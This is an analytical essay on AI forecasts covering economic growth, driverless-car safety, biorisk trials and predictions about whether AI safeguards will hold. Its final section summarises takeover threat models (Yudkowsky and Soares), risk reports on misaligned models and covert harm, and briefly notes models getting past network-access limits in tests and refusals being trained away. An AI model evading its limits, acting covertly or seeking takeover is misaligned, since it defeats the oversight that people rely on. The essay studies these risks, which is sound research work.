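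They then assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks, which made up 7% of employment, and assist workers in another 63%. They based the assisted workers' productivity gains on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, and assumed that most of the replaced workers would find new, slightly less productive jobs. Together, these effects would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour for ten years, or roughly 15% in all.

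| Factor | Acemoglu | Goldman Sachs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Share of those that firms automate in the ten years | 23% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Saving on each | 27% | 60% | 2.2 |
| Adjustment for labour's share of costs | 0.535 | None | 1.9 |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.66% | 15% | 23 |

(Goldman's economists added up effects on workers and did not multiply factors, so the 60% is simply the saving that their total implies. They needed no adjustment for labour's share because they were forecasting output per hour.)

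The two forecasts have nearly the same estimate of how many tasks AI could affect. They differ most in their estimates of how many of those tasks firms will hand over to AI in the period. If Acemoglu had assumed that firms would hand over all of them, the gap would shrink from 23-fold to about fivefold.

The forecasts also cover different periods. Acemoglu's ten years start immediately, while Goldman's start when about half of businesses have adopted AI. Electric motors and personal computers reached that point about 20 years after they were invented. So the forecasts could both be right, Acemoglu's for the 2020s and Goldman's for a later decade. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* put dates on the bank's forecast, and the boost to American growth by 2034 was only 0.4 percentage points.

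Both sets of inputs are old. Acemoglu's 27% describes what chatbots could do for customer service staff and writers in about 2022, and his 23% does not concern language models. Better AI should raise both numbers. The estimates in Hatzius and colleagues' model depend heavily on what AI is assumed to be able to do. AI that can only skim a short article for its main point adds 0.3 points a year, while AI that can analyse the cost of medical care across all American hospitals adds 2.9. Spreading the gains over 30 years would cut the baseline to a third.

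### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that allows a more direct comparison of opinion. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants made forecasts for the American economy, both overall and for cases in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. The survey took eight hours on average.

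The median participant in every group expected growth of around 2.5% a year up to 2030, only slightly above the recent pace, even though the average economist gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. The economists most often explained this by saying that technologies take a long time to spread. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and electricity.

| US growth per year, 2045–2049, with rapid AI progress | Median | Typical 80% range |
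|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median forecast came near the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed, but slower growth could still matter. By the economists' medians, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid progress than in their overall forecast. They also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force by then, down from 62% now, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

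Karger and colleagues also tested why economists disagree. The economists' forecasts spread out when they all assumed the same rapid progress in AI, which suggests that their dispute is not mainly about how good AI will become. In a statistical breakdown, most of the long-run disagreement came from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy. Forecasts of extinction in the 2022 tournament showed a similar pattern.

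Published estimates of AI's contribution to economic growth, such as Acemoglu's and Goldman's, differ about as widely as estimates of the risk of extinction. Forecasters can seem to disagree much more about harms, because the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction by 2100 in that tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, while the economists' range for growth was 1% to 7%, a factor of seven. This comparison is unfair, partly because the first range shows how far people differ from each other and the second shows how unsure a typical economist is. The second range also covers all growth, most of which would happen without AI. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the economists' range for AI's own contribution runs from minus one to plus five percentage points, so they are not even sure that it is positive.

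### One year of productivity data

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% over the past year, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Hatzius and colleagues had put the normal rate at 1.5% in 2023, and the 0.6-point difference would include the effects of AI and everything else that had changed. Growth was less than 0.2 points above the 1.94% average that Karger and colleagues use as their baseline for 2025.

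Neither figure is enough to show which growth forecast is right, because productivity growth also varies for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, it typically rises as a recession ends, because sales recover before firms hire. If this noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point a year, an economist needs about (1.645/d)² years of data to detect a boost of d points with 95% confidence, even knowing exactly what growth would have been without AI. Goldman's boost of 1.5 points would be detectable within two years of starting, the boost of 0.4 points after about 17 years, and Acemoglu's 0.07 after more than 500.

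The 2.1% figure therefore makes it unlikely that a 1.5-point boom has already begun, but Goldman's economists had not predicted one by 2026. The figure is also consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but this is weak evidence for the forecast because almost any figure would be consistent with it.

Productivity statistics also miss benefits that people get cheaply or for free. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much the average American chatbot user would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert forecast for 2026 was about $450, far more than most users pay. This is weak evidence of the size of the benefit, because it is only a forecast of a survey result and a minority of heavy users pulls the average up, but it does suggest that the official data leave out some of the benefit.

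### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of AI extinction too unreliable for policy, but they also forecast how fast AI will change the economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that the largest effects will take decades. They separate the invention of new AI methods from product development, the decision to use those products, and the spread of that use through society. Invention can be very quick, but each later stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed.

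One limit is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whom to release on bail. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, because organisations find complex models hard to check. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why they are careful. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

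Another limit is that organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

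This forecast has a firmer basis than most in this field because it can draw on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. Whether AI is comparable to them is disputed, because a system that could reorganise a factory by itself would remove part of the delay. AI companies' revenue has also grown much faster than forecasters expected, and businesses seldom keep paying for tools they don't use. But the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect AI to assist only about 10% of American working hours in 2030.

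Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks, like benefits, come mainly from using AI rather than inventing it, so slow adoption gives society time to deal with them. The argument holds for AI errors in a power grid, which can happen only after a utility puts AI in charge of something. It holds much less well for cyberattacks, because a single criminal group can misuse a new model on the day it is released, whereas millions of firms have to change their habits before AI raises national income.

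### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

Promoters of driverless cars, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples of slow adoption, made forecasts that proved badly wrong. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected driverless cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

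Driverless cars are also the best-studied case of the harm that caution might cause. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared letting companies sell the cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average human driver with making companies wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

In simplified form, their model gives the lives saved in a year as

D × a × s

where D is the number of people who would die if humans did all the driving, a is the share of miles that driverless cars cover, and s is how much safer they are. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 5% of miles and were 10% safer, they would save 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 185 people a year. At 80% of miles and 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. The full model also lets the user vary how fast people replace their cars, how much more they travel, and how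 quickly both kinds of car improve.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined.

| | Early sale | Late sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety compared with human drivers at that point | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

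In this example, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. Early sale saved more lives than waiting in the long run in every scenario tested, and in the short run in most of them.

The merely adequate cars of the 2020s contribute little to that total. If sales start early, cars become about 90% safer by 2035, and most of the advantage comes from having so many on the road once they are that safe. The result therefore depends on the assumptions that cars improve quickly through public use and that a strict standard would delay sales by many years. If companies could reach the same standard through test fleets and simulation by 2030, the advantage of selling early would be far smaller.

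The model also omits public backlash. Kalra thought that a crash by even a fairly safe car might halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome, so she favoured a standard somewhere between the two. (Her husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.) A milder backlash followed in October 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the next year, though Cruise's rival Waymo continued operating.

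### What happened after 2020

Kalra and Groves assumed, rather than forecast, that consumers would be able to buy driverless cars in 2020. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), they state that their model does not predict how fast the cars will spread and only calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions. Still, the date made the harm from waiting look immediate, and it was far too early. In July 2025, vehicles that needed little or no attention from a driver were generally limited to particular services in a few cities in four states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

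The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports that Waymo's driverless cars covered 20.9 million miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5 million in Los Angeles in 2024. In 2020 they covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix. Despite this growth, Waymo's cars accounted for only about one in 80,000 of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

No American law kept the cars off the road until they were nearly perfect. Federal guidelines in 2017 were voluntary, and many cities were competing to host tests. The companies were late because the engineering was harder than they had forecast. Regulation therefore did not prevent the cars from saving the lives that RAND's early-sale scenario projected for 2020 to 2026. That projection belongs with the forecasts of benefits that were too optimistic, such as the Atomic Energy Commission's forecast of 1,000 reactors.

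The cars that do exist seem to be very safe. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That would meet the 75% standard in *The Enemy of Good* but not the 90% one. Waymo compiled these figures itself. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government, but IIHS points out that no national rule requires them to report mileage, and that Waymo's competitors publish little or none. Outsiders can therefore check the number of crashes more easily than the rate.

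Waymo has also driven too few miles for us to conclude much about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so we would expect about three deaths if humans had driven the same distance as Waymo, and probably fewer on city streets. Waymo started driving on freeways more recently. In November 2026 California barred it from them after several of its cars drove into a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Waymo said nobody had been hurt.

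Restrictions on driverless cars could now lead to avoidable deaths, which was not true in 2020. If the cars covered a tenth of the miles driven in the United States and reduced deaths by the same proportion as they seem to reduce injuries, they would save about 3,000 lives a year. The number of those lives lost under a strict rule depends on how fast companies could build the cars without it.

### Why nobody can name the people who lost out

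In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators spent a year and a half on the case. Uber stopped testing on public roads for months and later sold its driverless-car division. More than 36,000 other people died on American roads that year. Better cars might have saved some of them, but nobody can say which ones, so no family knows that it has a complaint. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in 1968 between an identified life, which people will spend almost anything to save, and a statistical one.

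The difference affects regulators. An official who approves a dangerous car may have to face a victim's family at a hearing, but one who delays a safe car will not. This is a reason to expect officials to underestimate the harm from delay, although companies selling the product have a strong incentive to point it out to them.

Properly measuring the harm done by a restriction requires estimating what would have happened without it. Economists could do this for Germany's closed reactors because the plants had years of operating data and the replacement power came from known sources. The effect of restricting driverless cars on road deaths is nearly as easy to estimate, because the number of deaths is known and researchers will eventually be able to compare cities that got the cars at different times.

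For AI in general, the estimate is based on much less evidence. Nobody knows which drugs an unbuilt system would have found, or whether they would have reached the people who needed them. Many of the LEAP panel's forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much against tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems already keep patients from getting existing treatments. If they are right, a rule that delayed such drugs by a year would cause far fewer deaths than the gap of 1.1 million a year between the panel's fast and slow forecasts for 2050.

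## AI and biological weapons: risk forecasts tested by experiment

An AI system that knows enough biology to help design a drug may also know enough to help someone make a dangerous virus. Researchers can break this danger into steps and test some of them, which is rarely possible with forecasts of AI catastrophe. So far they have tested whether AI has an expert's knowledge and whether that knowledge helps an untrained person in a laboratory. Forecasters who predicted the results beforehand underestimated one and overestimated the other.

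### The steps from a chatbot to an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. In simplified form, the yearly chance is

people × able × unstopped × willing × takes off

The factors are the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share of those whom the police and other defences would fail to stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. Righetti multiplied these factors separately for biologists with doctorates, people with a science degree and everyone else, then added the results.

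His central estimate was 0.15% a year. It rose to about 1% if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make influenza and also helped attackers with their planning. He gave an attack a 20% chance of spreading widely, so these figures imply roughly one attack every 130 years without the extra AI help and one every 20 years with it. The 90% range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15%, the same as his central estimate without the extra help, to about 13%.

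Splitting the risk into separate estimates lets a critic see which ones to dispute, though it doesn't make them reliable. Someone who thinks 1% is far too high might argue that few graduates would pick up the laboratory skills, which a trial can test. But a trial can't test how many people would want to start an epidemic, a share that Righetti assumed AI would double among graduates.

Older forecasts in this field were much harder to learn from. In a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, specialists gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, so the forecast may count as correct, but that would not be evidence about the risk of an epidemic.

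### A test score that came five years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also asked how the risk would change if AI reached various abilities. The median expert put it at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it.

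Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) also found that o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists on the questions without images.

But the questions are so hard that a model can score twice as well as an expert and still get most of them wrong. Experts score 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model. The report also cautions that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. AI companies still use such tests to help decide whether a model has crossed their thresholds for biological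 risk.

The experts seem to have treated the test score and the real ability as almost the same thing. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.5% if AI achieved a high test score and 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, even though the second would be far more alarming. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly, but if a model can pass the test without giving many people the ability, then 1.5% was too high.

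In a third forecast, which nobody has tested, the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* lowered their 1.25% to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were in place. That would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. AI companies would keep the files of their leading models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving harmful answers. The law would require companies that sell made-to-order genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The forecast depends heavily on the files staying private, because anyone with a copy of a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

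### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI's knowledge helps people with almost no laboratory experience. The experiment, run in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

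Every participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure of success, which was completing three core tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. The trial used a harmless virus.

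Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true success rate without AI, the rate with AI could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

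The partial results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded on the easiest core task, compared with 55% of the internet group. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added a statistical model that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

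Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. This is a good reason to expect few people to complete all three, but multiplying the separate success rates gives too low a figure. The internet group's rates were 55%, 18% and 12%, which multiply to 1.2%, yet 6.6% of the group completed all three. The steps weren't independent, as was also true of the reactor safety systems that Rasmussen's team studied. People who were good at one task tended to be good at the others, and nobody could start one of the tasks without first passing another. Multiplying the chances of each step towards an epidemic can also give too low a forecast if the few people able to complete one step are unusually able to complete the next.

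The trial could have overstated or understated what novices can do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so finishing the tasks does not show that someone could do the whole job alone. On the other hand, participants worked part-time for eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take much longer. Many also made limited use of the AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed it a picture of their work. (The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped to pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.)

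### Who predicted the result

While the trial was running or awaiting analysis, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people in each trial group would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
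|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' forecasts were closest to both success rates. The virologists' were the furthest off, although the virologists knew the most about the work, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. Perhaps experienced people forget how hard such work is for beginners. However, the samples were small, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

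The ranking also depends on which forecast is judged. The virologists were closest on the ratio of the two medians, which measures how much AI would help. Their ratio of 1.3 is also near the 1.4 from the pooled analysis. They were badly wrong about how well novices would do but may have been roughly right about AI's contribution. The trial cannot rule out the full sample's ratio of 2.3, which lies inside the confidence interval. It does clearly contradict the forecast that about a quarter of novices with AI would succeed.

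### A fourfold gain on a computer

Another experiment, published in the same month as the trial, found that AI helped novices greatly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

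A critique, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. That is a 3.4-fold increase, so the published figure of 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The study was also small. Ten people from outside science answered most of the question sets, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and another 47 with scientific backgrounds did the programming tasks. The gain is still too large to dismiss because of these limitations.

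Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. On a written problem, a novice can submit the model's answer without understanding it, and the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice correctly, notice when it has failed and work out what to ask next. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a procedure instead of just describing it.

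The laboratory tasks also left less room for improvement. AI can make people four times as successful only if they succeed at most a quarter of the time without it. On the written problems, people without AI succeeded about 5% of the time. On the easiest core task in the trial, the internet group succeeded 55% of the time, so AI could not have doubled that rate even if everyone who used it had succeeded.

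On the harder tasks, where there was room for improvement, the mid-2025 models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. For one step that needed only a computer, the original analysis had counted nearly everyone in the AI group who attempted it as successful, but the review found that only about half of those participants had a plan that could have worked. Some failures that looked like clumsiness were therefore planning errors, and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that led to them.

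This weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, that the need for practical skill will protect us however much information AI can provide. Specialists call such skill "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together basic techniques that people learn in weeks and expert judgement that takes years. The internet group's 55% success rate on a task that specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher supports their argument. But calling the barrier a myth overstates the case, since more than nine in ten people in each group failed to finish the core tasks. Another trial with newer models could test how much of the barrier would remain with better advice.

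### What happened to the epidemic forecasts

AI passed the virology test more than five years before most forecasters expected, which by the experts' figures should have raised the estimated yearly risk of an epidemic fivefold. AI then helped novices in the laboratory less than forecasters expected, which should have lowered the estimate. Parry and colleagues' survey shows how much people actually changed their estimates. It asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage.

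Before learning the trial's result, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.3%. By then AI had already matched the top virologists, and experts in the earlier study had put the risk at 1.5% if that happened. The two surveys had different samples, and some respondents may have been counting on safeguards. Still, the fivefold increase that experts had predicted does not seem to have appeared in forecasts once the condition was met. A government that had planned to tighten its rules when AI passed the test would have been acting on a risk estimate that forecasters no longer seemed to hold.

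After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median forecast fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are small for such a surprising result, but they make sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, they roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, to 0.7%, although the success rate was five times as high.

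The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. After overestimating AI once, they may now be underestimating it, especially if bad advice caused as many of the failures as Rodriguez and his co-authors think.

Researchers struggle to run trials fast enough to keep up with new AI models. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors says that companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. He proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker written tests. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a large AI company, but it took four people more than a year to set up and run. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, also discuss how hard it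 is to draw valid conclusions from such trials when the technology changes so quickly.

Even a perfect series of trials with novices would leave out people who already have the skills. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude model for research that might have supported weapons development. Such people can already do the step at which most of the novices failed, so the trial provides little evidence of how much AI could help them.

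Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens would not settle the yearly risk either. If someone began by thinking 0.3% and 1.5% were equally likely to be right, ten years without an epidemic would raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 53%.

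## Predictions that AI safeguards will hold or fail

The biosecurity experts who expected two safeguards to remove most of the added risk from AI were forecasting how well the safeguards would work, as AI companies do whenever they assure the public that a model is safe enough to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, predict that every safeguard will fail once AI becomes much more intelligent than people.

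### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, will kill everyone on Earth if anyone builds it with methods like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers make an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it produces the outputs they want, not by writing its behaviour line by line, and that nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers. They argue that training a model to behave well does not reliably make it want what its trainers want. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and sex as means to that end. People later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let them satisfy those tastes without serving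 that end.

They next claim that an AI able to finish long, difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently and work around obstacles. Hardly any goals, they say, would be best served by leaving humans alone, because humans use energy and land and might switch the AI off or build a rival. They argue that a superintelligence would win the conflict, even though nobody can say how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. Finally, they argue that people get only one attempt, because engineers can learn from the failures of weak systems but nobody would survive to learn from the failure of a system that can kill everyone.

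The claims about training have the most evidence. Few researchers dispute that engineers grow AI more than they design it, and Anthropic's risk reports include a category for known misalignment. There is also some evidence of persistence, since models have got past limits on their network access during tests. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has tested what one would do with people or whether it would win, and nobody could safely test the claim about a single attempt.

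The philosopher William MacAskill wrote perhaps the strongest reply, in a short review soon after the book came out. He thinks evolution is a poor analogy because developers can test a model in strange situations and retrain it, whereas evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would keep maximising their offspring in new surroundings. He also argues that an AI with imperfect goals would not necessarily attempt a takeover, since a cautious one might prefer a modest share that it can get by cooperating to a gamble on taking everything. He adds that if AI improves gradually, people will have many nearly superhuman systems to learn from and can use them to supervise the next.

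Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from systems too weak to overpower humanity may not carry over to one that can. How much this matters depends on how much more capable each new model is than the last. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the jump from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress. That is a reason not to count on small steps, though the jump was far smaller than one from a harmless system to an unstoppable one.

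Even someone who finds each claim plausible should hesitate to accept Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 95%. If the argument depends on four claims that are still in dispute, each must have a probability of about 98.7%, given the ones before it, for their joint probability to reach 95% (0.987⁴ ≈ 0.95). The formula for flawed risk calculations also lowers an estimate this high. But it does not justify a low estimate, because AI could still kill everyone in some way that the argument does not cover.

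### The doomed rock climber

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AI safeguards will fail, and conclude that people should stop building the systems those safeguards are meant to control. Cappelen and colleagues start from the same assumption but conclude that safety work may make the failure worse.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" argues that safety measures can make an AI failure worse by letting the system become more powerful before it fails. It compares them to chalk for a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she asks for chalk four feet up, the kind thing is to refuse, because a better grip would only let her climb higher first, and she would break her neck instead of an ankle. In the AI version, height stands for the AI's power, and the fall is a failure directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean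 instruments do not grow more dangerous.

A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Let h be the chance of failure each year and g the yearly growth in the damage a failure would do. Measured against the damage from a failure today, the expected damage is

h + h(1 − h)(1 + g) + h(1 − h)²(1 + g)² + … = h / (1 − (1 − h)(1 + g))

as long as (1 − h)(1 + g) is below 1. If damage grows by 10% a year and the chance of failure is 20%, the expected damage is 0.2/0.12, or 1.7 times that of a failure today. Suppose safety work halves the chance to 10%. The expected damage rises to 0.1/0.01, or 10 times, because the failure comes later on average and some failures come very late indeed.

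Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, holism and mitigation.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. To support this, they have to show that safety improves faster than danger grows. Showing that safety measures make failures rarer isn't enough, since the model above already includes that effect. If the 10% chance of failure shrinks by a fifth every year, for instance, there is about a 60% chance that no failure ever happens. The expected damage then falls to about 0.6 times that of a failure today, which makes safety work clearly worth doing.

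Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast. Every safeguard depends on fallible people who write the rules and the code. Near-perfect safety takes precise control, while damage takes none. And even if AI helps to build the safeguards, its power to protect and its power to harm will fluctuate, so that one bad moment is enough. The point about fallible people is a good one. If human error keeps the chance of failure from ever falling below 1% a year, failure is again certain in the end, and in the model the expected damage grows without limit. But real damage has something close to a ceiling, because an AI can't kill more people than there are. (Cappelen and colleagues reply that it could do worse than kill them.)

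Holists accept that safety work makes the first failure worse but say that other things matter more. Some argue that a larger first failure teaches people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb, though they admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks one serious failure would end all climbing for good. Other holists argue that the benefits of AI before the disaster outweigh it, which Cappelen and colleagues call a gamble. The last version assumes that the final disaster will come whatever anyone does, so people may as well prevent the smaller ones on the way. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the effect of safety measures is complicated in this case, and add that a safer-looking industry would attract more money and might reach the disaster sooner.

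Mitigation means limiting the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary precautions such as antiviral drugs, and they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell. But they doubt that anything similar would work against a final catastrophe.

The argument therefore works only for people who are nearly sure that safeguards will fail, and that forecast has no track record. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that someone sceptical of such probabilities might reject the argument for that reason. The argument also applies to fewer safeguards than its conclusion suggests. Training a chatbot to be polite and reliable helps a company sell it and pay for a stronger one, but a rule that stops training until engineers have fixed a fault delays the stronger one.

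### What a company claims in a risk report

In a risk report, an AI company describes how its models could cause a catastrophe and argues that the risk, given its safeguards, is acceptably small. A safety case is a stricter version in which evidence must support every step of the argument. The aviation and nuclear power industries have used safety cases for years. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

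Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. In an argument that Mowshowitz goes through claim by claim, the company adds up the expected harm from three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that it exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would not stop.

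| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in certain situations only | Expected harm is low (with less confidence) | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The multiplication is correct by definition, so any dispute must be about the inputs. Mowshowitz accepts most of the claims for current models but rejects the one at the bottom right, reasoning that if Anthropic had not noticed that a model was severely misaligned in many situations, it would probably not have stopped the harm either. If the chance of such misalignment were 1% and safeguards would miss it one time in ten, the combined risk would be 0.1%. The combined risk would rise to 0.9% if safeguards would miss it nine times in ten because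 the tests had already missed it.

Many of Anthropic's claims also depend on a single assumption, that its models are not good at doing harm covertly. The company acknowledges that several other claims fail if this assumption is wrong, which is an example of what reactor engineers call a common-cause failure.

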